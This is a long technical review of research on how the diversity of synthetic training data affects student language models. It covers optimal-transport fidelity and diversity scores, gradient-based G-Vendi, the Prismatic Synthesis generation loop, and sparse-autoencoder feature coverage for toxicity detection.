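The formula of Kazdan and colleagues for same-meaning texts has almost exactly this form, with the correlation between gradients in place of the correlation between answers. A family of any size counts for at most $1/r$ examples. The exact value of $r$ matters fairly little, since the narrowest dataset counts for 14 examples when $r$ is 0.5 and still only 69 when $r$ is 0.1. But polling is only an analogy, because a pollster estimates one average, whereas a student model has to learn many methods, and a family may add nothing if the model can already use its method.

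### More seeds, better students

The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, on each dataset for two passes and tested them on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems. For both models, accuracy rose clearly with the number of seed problems. Because the datasets were about the same size, the models trained for about the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the difference.

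The 3-billion-parameter student did well even with few seeds. Perhaps it could already use most of the methods and mainly had to learn to write out its steps and put the answer in the right place, which a model can learn from a thousand versions of seven problems.

An eighth dataset contained one rewrite of every GSM8K training problem and none of the originals. Students of both sizes did better after training on it than after training on GSM8K itself. The researchers take this as a sign that their pipeline produces good data when the seeds are varied enough. But the two datasets should contain about the same variety of problems, so the advantage may well come from GPT-5.2's solutions.

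A result from reinforcement learning, where the student has no solutions to copy, fits that reading. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) trained a model on 2,195 hard maths problems, and it averaged 65.3 on four sets of competition questions. The model averaged 63.9 when it was trained instead on about as many synthetic problems derived from those seeds. The synthetic problems had been filtered for difficulty, so they were not simply too easy or too hard. The comparison with GSM8K is loose because these problems were harder and the kind of training was different.

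Two details of the GSM8K experiment may have skewed its results. The researchers saved several versions of each student during training and kept the one that did best on 200 examples held out from its own dataset. For the narrowest dataset, those examples were more rewrites of the same seven problems, so the version they kept may not have been the best on GSM8K as a whole. The seed problems also stayed in the datasets, so the share of human-written problems rose with the number of seeds, from 0.1 to 10 per cent. This probably mattered little, given how well students trained on the eighth dataset did with no human-written problems.

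The larger limit is that the experiment tests the students only on GSM8K. Using more seeds makes the training set cover more of the kinds of problem found in GSM8K, which raises scores on the GSM8K test. The experiment doesn't show whether the students also got better at other kinds of problem, such as competition maths.

### Fidelity and diversity as transport costs

The researchers also wanted to predict a dataset's usefulness before training a model on it. They used *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one pile of sand into another with the least work, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance. Each synthetic problem is a heap of sand located at its embedding, and the target is a *reference* dataset that represents everything the synthetic one should cover.

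Suppose the synthetic problems sit at positions $x_i$ with shares $a_i$, and the reference problems at positions $y_j$. If every synthetic problem may simply go to the nearest reference problem, the total cost is

$$F = \sum_i a_i \min_j \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert.$$

This fidelity cost, $F$, is low if every synthetic problem resembles something in the reference, even if they all resemble the same thing. If every reference problem must also receive its full share of the sand, the lowest possible cost is $W$. The extra requirement can't lower the cost, so $W$ is at least $F$. The difference $D = W - F$ is the diversity cost, the extra cost of covering the whole reference. The researchers report fidelity and diversity as scores, on which higher is better.

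A reference with half its problems at position 0 on a line and half at position 10 is enough to show how the two costs come apart:

| Synthetic dataset | Fidelity cost $F$ | Full cost $W$ | Diversity cost $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% at 1, 10% at 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Half at 1, half at 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half at 3, half at 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the top row, half the sand moves 1 unit and the other half moves 9, so the average distance is 5. Copying every problem a thousand times would not change this average, because it depends only on each problem's share of the dataset. Placing a few problems at 9 lowers the average a little, and an even split removes the part due to low diversity. The last dataset covers both halves of the reference but doesn't match either very closely. Unlike the Vendi score, this measure needs a reference, and it doesn't reward a dataset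 for including useful kinds of problem that the reference lacks.

The researchers used the eighth dataset as the reference instead of GSM8K itself. It came from the same pipeline as the others and had all of GSM8K as its seeds. GSM8K's own problems and solutions have a human style, so part of their distance to any synthetic dataset would reflect style instead of problem structure.

They had first tried the measures on Wikipedia articles and academic papers, sorting the texts into clusters and comparing the clusters. As they increased the number of categories in a dataset from one to ten, the diversity score rose significantly in all ten collections, while fidelity showed no significant trend in eight of them. Clustering failed on the maths problems. Several standard methods found no well-separated groups, even though the researchers had built the narrowest dataset from seven families.

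This is probably because GPT-4.1 changed the story of each seed problem but kept its structure, while embeddings mostly reflect the story. The researchers gave up on clusters and instead computed the costs from the individual problems, approximating the full cost. Differences in structure too small to form visible groups apparently still add up over thousands of problems.

Across the seven datasets, the diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the accuracy of the 1-billion-weight student. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). These estimates are imprecise because there are only seven datasets. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, are 0.82 to 0.996 for diversity and −0.95 to 0.17 for fidelity, so fidelity may have had a strong negative relation with accuracy or practically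 none.

The more serious problem is that the researchers varied only the number of seeds. Any quantity that rises steadily with the number of seeds will correlate strongly with accuracy here, including the number of seeds itself, which the developer already knows. A diversity score becomes useful when datasets differ in several ways at once, but the correlations are weaker in those cases. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared 112 settings of a generator whose texts were used to train detectors of unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user. Selection scores that included diversity correlated positively with the detectors' performance in every comparison, but the correlation never exceeded 0.49.

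### Topics, instructions and answers

An older study, *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024), examined a similar question about pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. It measured diversity by having a language model sort texts into groups. The model first reads samples of the dataset and writes criteria for grouping its texts. It then receives ten random texts at a time, groups them by those criteria, and checks its groups. The *LLM cluster score* is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, averaged over 5,000 draws. Ten texts that all differ score 10, five pairs score 2.5, and a single group scores 0.1.

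GPT-4o wrote textbook-style passages for them on either 100,000 or 300,000 topics, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. Chen and colleagues gave each of these datasets the same total weight in training, next to a much larger amount of real text, and averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks. They conclude that more topics help. Two of their datasets have the same number of passages, three million, and so allow a fixed-size comparison:

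| Model | 100,000 topics, 30 passages each | 300,000 topics, 10 passages each |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 50.50 | 50.65 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 51.96 | 52.38 |
| 1.4 billion weights | 55.06 | 55.30 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 58.20 | 58.03 |

The differences are tiny, and in one comparison the dataset with fewer topics scored higher. One of the eight benchmarks has only 100 questions, and chance on that benchmark alone could move the average by about half a point. So tripling the number of topics did little at equal size, which is not very surprising when the narrower dataset already had 100,000 topics.

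Varying the prompts had more effect. When Chen and colleagues kept the topics but asked for different styles and audiences, the larger model's average rose from 56.15 to 57.82. The GSM8K experiment varied the number of seeds a hundredfold, starting from seven. Additional seeds can add less if a dataset already covers most of what the test requires.

A fine-tuning example has two parts, the instruction and the response, and variety in one need not do the same as variety in the other. For a comparison published in 2026, Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro*, selected datasets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 instructions, with one model writing all the responses. They varied diversity in three ways, by the number of topics, by the number of descriptive tags, and by the number of different tokens of middling frequency. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and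 had another model compare its answers with those of a student trained on 10,000 random examples, where 50 means equally good. Their fitted lines imply these changes in score between the least and the most diverse dataset:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.37 | +1.67 | +1.45 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.93 | +3.75 | +2.07 |
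| Tokens in instructions | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Topics of responses | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.59 |
| Tags of responses | +3.61 | +1.71 | +2.00 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.35 | +6.68 | +10.06 |

Greater token variety helped in the responses but hurt in the instructions. Li and colleagues point out that fine-tuning normally computes the loss on the response alone, so variety in the responses changes what the model learns to produce. They suspect that the model needs recurring wording in the instructions to learn how to follow them, though they did not test this.

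The benefit of token variety remained when Li and colleagues held response length at about 500 tokens. Length could otherwise have explained the benefit, since longer responses have room for more different tokens and also went with higher scores (a correlation of 0.73). But when they counted words instead of the model's own tokens, they no longer found a clear benefit, which is harder to reconcile with their account that a varied vocabulary helps.

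### When more diversity made things worse

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, conclude that moderately diverse synthetic data works best when real data is scarce. They built seven datasets of equal size for each of two tasks, continuing short stories and answering questions about long texts. To vary diversity, they changed the number of topics given to the generator in the story task and replaced some of the distinct questions with paraphrases in the question task. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were unique. They then tested student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights by their loss on real examples.

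In the main comparison, more diversity lowered the loss on both tasks. Students trained on real stories still did better than those trained on the most diverse synthetic stories, even though the synthetic stories were more varied. The synthetic stories also became less like the real ones as the number of topics grew, which is a drop in fidelity in the terms of the GSM8K experiment. Their measured distance from the real stories was 2.45 for the least diverse dataset and 3.02 for the most diverse.

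The evidence that moderate diversity works best comes from the question-answering task. When Zhu, Lin and colleagues added synthetic examples to 2,204 real ones, the less diverse additions helped more, especially for the 1-billion-weight student. In further runs with datasets of several sizes, that student improved and then got worse as diversity increased, while the 124-million-weight student got worse throughout. They argue that a very small model already struggles with long texts, and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit.

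That is plausible, but the less diverse question sets were also slightly closer to the real data, and a student may have learned better from them for that reason. The question-answering results aren't fully consistent either, since the main comparison showed steady improvement. The safer conclusion is that extra variety can do more harm than good if it moves the examples away from the task or makes them too hard for the student.

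Filtering for variety can also reduce the number of examples. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a filter rejected ideas that were too similar to earlier ones. For an educational dataset, the strict setting left 197 training examples, too few for the classifier to learn from. A looser setting solved the problem.

### Can the measures be trusted?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current measure of fidelity and diversity is flawed. They tested six published pairs of measures with 14 simple checks on artificial data, where the right behaviour is known, and all the measures failed many of the checks. In one check, the real data has ten clusters and the synthetic data gradually loses nine of them, so a diversity measure should fall. In another, they stretch one variable, like changing metres to centimetres,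 which should make no difference.

The transport measures are newer and were not among the six. The toy example suggests that they would pass a simple version of the lost-cluster check, but the stretching check is a problem for any measure computed from raw distances. Their results also depend on the embedding and the reference chosen.

"Fidelity" and "diversity" also mean different things in different papers. In *SynAE* (2026), which deals with synthetic tests for tool-using agents, adding duplicates lowered both scores. Under the transport definition, duplicating every example equally changes neither. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the average distance between response embeddings, a common measure of diversity, had a correlation of −0.44 with the student's score, so a developer who used it to select datasets would have tended to pick the worse ones.

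The objection is a good reason to distrust the 0.973. It weakens the main result of the GSM8K experiment much less, because the researchers set the number of seeds themselves and measured accuracy on a test, without relying on a diversity score. Räisä and colleagues accept a stand-in measure only where the quantity of interest is impractical to measure directly. Here direct measurement was practical, since fine-tuning one student took an hour or two on a single graphics card. A developer with a small student and a suitable test can train on a few candidate datasets and compare the results.

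## Maths problems varied by character and by method of solution

To find out whether new stories teach a student as much as new methods, Jung and colleagues made two datasets of 100,000 maths problems each. Every prompt gave the generator a few seed problems and a *persona*, a short description of an invented character (a nurse, say) to build the new problem around. One dataset came from 10,000 seeds and only 100 personas, the other from 100 seeds and 10,000 personas. They then trained students on samples of each and tested them out of distribution:

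| | Many seeds, few personas | Few seeds, many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Student's score, 10,000 examples | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Student's score, 50,000 examples | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| Embedding Vendi score, 10,000 examples | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Embedding Vendi score, 50,000 examples | 30.8 | 31.2 |
| Gradient Vendi score, 10,000 examples | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient Vendi score, 50,000 examples | 103.6 | 87.9 |

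Training on the many-seeds dataset produced far higher scores at both sizes, and 10,000 of its problems produced higher scores than 50,000 of the others. Scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 8 points, but gaps of 17 and 21 points over five runs each are too large to be due to chance.

The worse dataset had the higher embedding diversity, though at 50,000 examples the difference was smaller than the variation between runs and is better described as a tie. A developer who compared the datasets by embedding diversity would have had no warning that one was so much worse.

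In the GSM8K experiment described above, from *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026), the problems' stories and solution methods became more varied together, so an embedding-based score could track accuracy. Jung and colleagues made one more varied and the other less so, and the embedding score followed the variety of the stories.

However, the design changes the number of seeds and the number of personas at once. It shows that a hundred times more personas can't replace a hundred times more seeds, but not whether extra personas help a developer who already has plenty of seeds. Testing that would require a third dataset with 10,000 seeds and 10,000 personas. The hundred seeds may also have missed whole areas of mathematics that the tests cover, in which case missing subjects would explain part of the gap.

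### Scores relative to a reference student

A score of 54.8 means that the student reached, on average, 54.8 per cent of a reference student's accuracy, not that it solved 54.8 per cent of the problems. Jung and colleagues trained the reference student from the same base model on their entire pool of 1.5 million synthetic problems. They divided the student's accuracy by the reference's on each of the seven tests, then averaged the seven ratios.

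Jung and colleagues divided the student's score on each test by the reference's because a three-point gap matters more on a hard test than on an easy one. Suppose the reference solves 60 per cent of an easy test and 12 per cent of a hard one, and a student solves 57 and 9 per cent. The ratios are 0.95 and 0.75, and their average, multiplied by 100, gives the student a score of 85. Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance differences on the hard test. To limit this, they used only tests on which the reference scored above 10 per cent.

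The tests ranged from elementary to college maths. One of them, GSM-IC, was closer to the training data than some others because it consists of GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added.

### From gradients to an effective number

The last two rows of the first table show *G-Vendi*, a Vendi score computed from loss gradients instead of embeddings. By the dot-product rule, training on an example has little effect on problems whose gradients are unrelated to its own. Jung and colleagues therefore reasoned that if you don't know which problems the student will face, the gradients of its training examples should be spread as widely as possible.

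The calculation starts with a small *proxy* model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which gets no extra training. For each problem, a program computes the gradient of the proxy's loss on the written solution. This gradient has one number for each of the proxy's half a billion weights.

The program then divides each gradient by its length, keeping only its direction, so the dot product of two gradients becomes the cosine of the angle between them. This discards information about how much each problem would change the weights, so a problem that the proxy solves easily counts as much as any other, even though its gradient is tiny.

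Half a billion numbers per example are too many to store for 100,000 examples, so the next step is a *random projection*. Take two normalised gradients $g$ and $h$ and a list of random signs $s_i$, each +1 or −1. Add up the entries of each gradient with these signs and multiply the two sums:

$$\Big(\sum_i s_i g_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j s_j h_j\Big) = \sum_i g_i h_i + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i s_j\, g_i h_j.$$

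The first term on the right is the cosine we want, because $s_i^2 = 1$. The terms in the other sum are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. One list of signs gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over 1,024 lists has a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, for unrelated gradients. Each example therefore needs only 1,024 numbers.

In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,024 numbers per document are enough for choosing data. They used gradients to select half of a set of 200,000 web documents, and 95.5 per cent of the selection was the same as with 17,920 numbers per document.

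The final step is to apply the Vendi formula to these cosines. For 100,000 examples, the table of similarities would have ten billion entries. A 1,024 by 1,024 table comparing the projected dimensions has the same non-zero eigenvalues and takes far less computation. Because there are at most 1,024 of these eigenvalues, the score can't exceed 1,024, however many examples there are. Jung and colleagues call G-Vendi unbounded, which is true only without the projection.

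By this measure, the 50,000 many-seeds problems are about as diverse as 104 problems with unrelated gradients. This doesn't mean they teach 104 skills. Two maths problems solved by different methods still have related gradients, partly because both solutions are English text with numbers.

### Which problems have similar gradients

For a few problems, Jung and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour by gradient and by embedding. In one problem, Carol's piggy bank holds \$4.55 in quarters and nickels, with seven more nickels than quarters, and the task is to find the number of nickels. The nearest neighbour by embedding is about Maria's piggy bank and only requires adding up coins. The nearest neighbour by gradient is about an investor who splits \$165,000 between stocks and bonds, with 4.5 times as much in stocks. Its story is different from Carol's, but both problems give a total and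 a relation between its two parts, and both solutions begin by introducing an unknown.

This is what a measure of methods should do, but another example is less convincing. In it, Marvin solves three times as many maths problems today as yesterday, and his friend solves twice as many as he does each day. The nearest neighbour by gradient is a problem about an aquarium in which half the fish are blue, there are 15 fewer orange fish than blue, and the rest are green. The solution to Marvin's problem uses multiplication and addition, while the aquarium solution uses halving and subtraction. However, both solutions open in nearly the same way, by stating one number and introducing the calculation of another from it.

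The proxy's loss is computed on the solution text, so the wording of the solution very likely has some effect. Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as favouring variety in "solution template". They chose their examples because they were easy to interpret, and say that many clusters of similar gradients are not. G-Vendi probably measures a mixture of the method and how the generator writes it up. That isn't necessarily a flaw when predicting what a student learns, because the student is trained to write such solutions. But a higher score doesn't by itself show that a dataset contains more methods.

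### Three hundred training sets

Two datasets are too few to judge a measure, so Jung and colleagues built 300 from their pools and trained a student on each. Half of the work was on maths, with datasets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 problems and a student with about a billion weights. The other half was on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The NLI datasets had 10,000 or 50,000 examples, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller model for classifying text.

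Random samples from one pool all have about the same diversity, so Jung and colleagues used other methods to get a wider range. To raise diversity, they sorted the pool into clusters, using gradients in some cases and embeddings in others, and drew evenly from them. To lower it, they started from a small sample and kept adding examples that closely resembled one already chosen. They also mixed datasets of different kinds.

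They then compared how well six measures predicted the students' out-of-distribution scores among datasets of equal size. A rank correlation of 1 means that the measure and the scores put the datasets in the same order:

| Measure | What it looks at | Rank correlation, maths | Rank correlation, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | How hard the text is for the proxy to predict | −0.63 | 0.60 |
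| 2-gram entropy | Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Embedding dissimilarity | Average distance between examples | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Embedding Vendi | Effective number by meaning | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Skill-set entropy | Variety of skills, as labelled by a model | 0.81 | – |
| G-Vendi | Effective number by gradient | 0.90 | 0.89 |

G-Vendi ranked first on both tasks. In maths, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model did only slightly better than counting word pairs. Perplexity can't serve as a general guide because its correlation was negative on one task and positive on the other.

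G-Vendi's lead over skill labels is less secure. Jung and colleagues had the 72-billion-weight model label each problem using an existing list of skills, which GPT-4 had extracted from GSM8K and MATH. If the 300 datasets were spread evenly over the tasks and sizes, each correlation rests on about 60 of them. The approximate 95 per cent intervals are then 0.84 to 0.94 for G-Vendi and 0.70 to 0.88 for skill labels, which overlap. The way the datasets were built also favoured G-Vendi, because Jung and colleagues deliberately spread them out by gradient and by embedding but not by skill. Skill labels also have the practical advantage of showing a developer which skills are rare, which G-Vendi cannot do because it is a single number.

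The 0.90 correlation also may not hold for ordinary choices between datasets. Some datasets in this experiment were deliberately made much narrower than those a developer would normally collect. Over a smaller range of diversity, the same amount of chance variation in the scores hides more of the trend. If diversity among a developer's candidates varied only a fifth as much as it did here, the standard correction for a restricted range would reduce a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.38. G-Vendi could then still identify a very narrow dataset, but it would be a poor way to choose between two reasonable ones.

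### Ten thousand examples against a hundred thousand

Because the datasets came in several sizes, Jung and colleagues could also compare the effects of size and diversity. Larger datasets generally gave better out-of-distribution results, but a diverse dataset of 10,000 problems often beat a less diverse one of 100,000 from the same pool. Test scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of G-Vendi.

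Size mattered more on the in-distribution tests (GSM8K and MATH), where a diverse set of 10,000 problems was less likely to beat even a set of 50,000. But among datasets of 100,000 problems, students did worse when G-Vendi was below about 40. More diversity above that level did not reliably help.

A likely explanation is that an in-distribution test mostly contains problem types that are common in the pool. Almost any large sample includes those types, and more examples give the student more practice at them. Out-of-distribution tests contain more of the rare types, and practice at the common types helps less with those.

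Student models trained on 100,000 diverse problems reached up to 80 per cent of the reference model's accuracy on out-of-distribution tests. They generally reached a much smaller share on in-distribution tests, where the reference model gained more from its 1.5 million training examples.

### Generating where the pool is sparse

Choosing diverse subsets can't add anything that the pool lacks. Jung and colleagues therefore designed a generation loop, also called Prismatic Synthesis, that adds examples where gradients are rare. It repeats these steps:

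1. Compute the gradients of all the examples in the pool with the proxy, and sort them into clusters. The number of clusters is 1 per cent of the number of examples, so a cluster has 100 members on average.
2. Show the generator five random examples from the pool and ask for a new one.
3. Add the new example only if it falls into one of the smaller half of the clusters.

The generator still writes mostly common types, which the loop discards. The loop works better than a single round of filtering because the examples it keeps go into later prompts. Suppose that 1 per cent of a pool of 10,000 problems belong to rare types, and that the generator writes rare types in the same proportion as the pool. Each round, it writes 10,000 problems and the developer keeps only the rare ones. Over four rounds, the number of rare problems rises from 100 to 200, 398, 784 and 1,519, and their share of the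 pool reaches 13 per cent. If the prompts always used the original pool, there would be only 500 rare problems after four rounds. Even with the feedback, more than 96 per cent of the 40,000 new problems are discarded. If a type is missing from the pool, the generator has to produce it by chance before the loop can make it more common.

For the maths version, Jung and colleagues started from 94,000 problems in the existing OpenR1-Math collection. The 72-billion-parameter model wrote new problems, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved each one three times. They kept problems for which at least two of the answers agreed, then removed any that resembled test questions. This left a million problems.

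Jung and colleagues compared the loop with two simpler recipes, which were prompting with five examples, with and without personas. This time, the student models had 7 billion weights and the tests were harder, including questions from the AIME, an American competition. Personas gave the best results below 5,000 examples but soon stopped helping after that. Both simple recipes levelled off at about the same accuracy between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, while students trained on data from the loop kept improving. But Jung and colleagues generated only 100,000 examples with each simple recipe, so the claim that the loop does better at a million rests on the assumption that the other two curves would have stayed flat.

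The finished model, PrismMath-7B, averaged 75.3 per cent on seven maths tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that learned from a 671-billion-weight model, averaged 72.8 per cent and scored lower on six of the seven. PrismMath-7B had the highest score of all the models in the study on four of the tests.

This result is impressive for data from a much smaller generator, but it is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. A model from the OpenR1 project, which supplied the seeds, averaged 71.1 after training on roughly a tenth as many examples as PrismMath-7B. PrismMath-7B's higher score could come from having more examples, more diverse examples, the answer check, or a different starting model.

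More data cannot explain the NLI result. A student trained on 515,000 examples from the loop averaged 74.3 per cent on eight tests, compared with 66.2 per cent for one trained on 943,000 examples from three existing datasets. Differences in quality could still explain some of the gap.

### How far the correlation carries over

All 300 datasets came from one pool per task, with the same generator and prompts, so the quality of the examples hardly varied. Jung and colleagues did this on purpose, and they warn that G-Vendi alone cannot rank two datasets made in different ways. In the BARE experiments, for example, correcting the assistant's problems helped the student a great deal without making the problems more varied.

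Most of the student models were small, so as a check Jung and colleagues trained three different students on each of five maths datasets of 10,000 problems. More diverse datasets gave better results in every case, and the choice of dataset changed the out-of-distribution accuracy of a student with 8 billion weights by up to 25 per cent. This is some reassurance that the finding doesn't depend on small students, though five datasets are few.

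The choice of proxy matters somewhat. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the proxy, the measure's rank correlation with students' scores on the 10,000-problem datasets was 0.91, about the same as the original proxy's 0.90. With the base version of the original proxy, it fell to 0.77. Jung and colleagues call the measure stable, which is fair for the two assistant models but overstates the result for the base model. Gradients may also transfer poorly between models that differ more than these. Lee and colleagues tried to save computing time by using only the last few layers of the network, but this shortcut can fail. For the proxy that Jung and colleagues used, similarities computed from the last three layers' gradients had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those from full gradients, but with two layers it was only 0.26.

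There is little evidence from other teams. A one-line entry on the link aggregator backlist reports that in 83 experiments on synthetic pretraining data, most diversity measures failed to predict quality, but G-Vendi stood out. This would be the broadest confirmation so far, but the entry gives no numerical results.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages, for example as maths problems, and trained student models on the results. Qwen 3 always produced a problem with a solution, while SmolLM2 did so only 68 per cent of the time. Yet students trained on SmolLM2's output did better, averaging 16.6 against 14.5 over four formats. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to repetition in Qwen 3's output, where 7,619 of 10,000 samples opened with the same label. However, the two generators also differ in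 other ways, including SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks. When Niklaus and colleagues tested the idea more generally with embedding-based Vendi scores, they found only a weak correlation of −0.29 between uniform formatting and students' results.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, compared gradient diversity with other measures on synthetic data, and again it did best, though they were predicting a different outcome. Many selection methods score each example separately and value a group at the average of its members. Jiao and Xiong measured how far this average was from the effect of training on the whole group. The error grew with the spread of the gradients within the group, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.63, compared with at most 0.48 for the Vendi score and 0.57 for compression. Gradient diversity therefore shows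 where scoring examples separately is unreliable, but a group with high gradient diversity may be good or bad for the student.

The most direct test is to raise G-Vendi on purpose and see whether students improve. Lee and colleagues did this with web text. They gave every document in a large collection a weight, adjusted the weights to maximise G-Vendi, and kept the documents with the highest weights. A random sample of 500,000 documents scored 315, and their selection scored about 800, which is not far from the ceiling of 1,024. They then trained models of about a billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens and averaged ten tests:

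| How the documents were chosen | DCLM collection | FineWeb collection |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| For diversity | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| For quality | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| For both | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Selecting for diversity alone raised average scores by 0.4 and 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues call this consistent, but scores on individual tests changed by much more. On FineWeb, one rose by 6.9 points and another fell by 6.6, so the average gain could easily be chance. Selecting for diversity and quality together raised the averages by 1.5 and 1.4 points, which is more convincing, although selecting for quality alone had made the FineWeb model slightly worse. The study is also not fully independent, since Yejin Choi is an author of both papers.

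Web text is already far more varied than a pool of problems that one model wrote from two sets of seeds, so it is not surprising that extra diversity did less here. But the result means that, despite the strong correlation Jung and colleagues found, a given rise in G-Vendi shouldn't be expected to improve the student by a fixed amount.

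## Counting which of a model's internal features a dataset activates

A developer can tell from a low G-Vendi score that a dataset is narrow, but not what to add. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also produces a list of what is missing. A language model has internal features that each activate on a particular kind of content, such as talk of burglary. The measure is the number of these features that a dataset activates at least once.

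### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues used for most of their work, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model uses it to represent many concepts, each spread over many numbers.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers call the entries *features*, and ideally each one responds to a single recognisable thing. If $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ is a table of weights with one column per feature, the autoencoder computes the feature values $z$ and then rebuilds the activations from them:

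$$z = \max(0,\, xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zW^{\top}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using many features. To keep both small, the autoencoder has to describe each token accurately with only a few features. Li and colleagues used a stricter version that keeps only the 20 most strongly activated of 65,536 features at each token. They trained it on a layer about halfway through the model, which took four and a half hours on four graphics cards.

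This training doesn't label the features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Li and colleagues collected the ten short passages that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-4o mini summarise them. Feature 2039 responds to questions about robbery and burglary, feature 17612 to requests for help with cheating in exams, and feature 46477 to the word "According". GPT-4o mini then used written criteria to judge whether each feature was relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, it accepted the first two features and rejected the third.

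### Coverage of a reference set

An example activates a feature if the feature's value rises above a chosen threshold at any token. *Feature Activation Coverage* (FAC) compares a dataset with a reference set that represents the task:

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{\text{relevant features that the dataset activates}}{\text{relevant features that the reference set activates}}.$$

If the reference set activates 80 relevant features and the dataset activates 60 of them, FAC is 0.75. The other 20 are the missing features. Adding a thousand examples that activate only the same 60 would leave FAC at 0.75. On their project page, Li and colleagues give the example of two questions about cheating in an exam that share few words but activate the same feature.

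Li and colleagues motivate the measure with an upper bound on a student's error. One term of the bound grows with the distance between the features of the real and the synthetic text. This distance is infinite if the synthetic text lacks any feature that the real text has, and finite if every such feature appears even rarely, which is a reason to fill gaps first. However, another term shrinks as the synthetic data becomes more predictable, and on its own it would favour copies of a single example. The bound doesn't prove that more coverage helps.

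The paper calculates its FAC percentages over fewer features than the definition includes, because it leaves out those that the starting set of synthetic examples already covered. For toxicity detection, the reference set was 8,637 examples from a collection of conversations with assistants. These examples activated 214 relevant features that were missing from the starting set. The finished dataset activated 175 of those 214, which gives the reported FAC of 81.8 per cent.

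### Turning a missing feature into an example

For each missing feature, the generator receives the summary and some of the passages that activate the feature, and writes a few candidate examples. The autoencoder scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become a pair of demonstrations. The generator then writes more candidates with this pair in its prompt. A filter removes those that don't activate the feature, and the highest-scoring of the rest go into the dataset. For the burglary feature, one result was a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour.

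The demonstrations help because text can be about the right subject and still barely activate the feature. Without them, the generated examples covered 149 of the 214 features, and adding the pair of demonstrations raised this to 175. With a much stricter threshold, the count rose from 20 to 39. The same dataset can cover 82 or 18 per cent of the features depending on how strongly a feature must respond, so FAC scores are comparable only at the same threshold.

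### More features or more examples

To separate the effect of coverage from that of the number of examples, Li and colleagues targeted 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing features. In one version they wrote one example per feature, which gave 61, 124, 185 and 200 examples after filtering. In the other they always used 200 examples, so each targeted feature had about three examples at 30 per cent coverage.

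They tested the resulting toxicity classifiers on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 real user queries of which about 7 per cent are toxic. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged queries that really are toxic, averaged as the classifier flags more and more of them. Random flagging would score about 7, and a perfect classifier 100. The appendix also has results for two other tasks, choosing the better of two answers (reward modelling) and following instructions:

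| Missing features targeted | Toxicity score | Reward modelling, accuracy (%) | Instructions, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 10.19 |
| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 18.06 |
| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 21.26 |

The toxicity score rose at every step in both versions. At 30 per cent, going from 61 to 200 examples added only half a point. Spreading 200 examples over all the features instead added another 3 to 3.5 points (the score of 45.60 isn't labelled by version in the appendix). In a separate test, Li and colleagues targeted every missing feature and raised the number of examples per feature from one to five. The 800 additional examples raised the score by less than a point, from 49.12 to 49.91.

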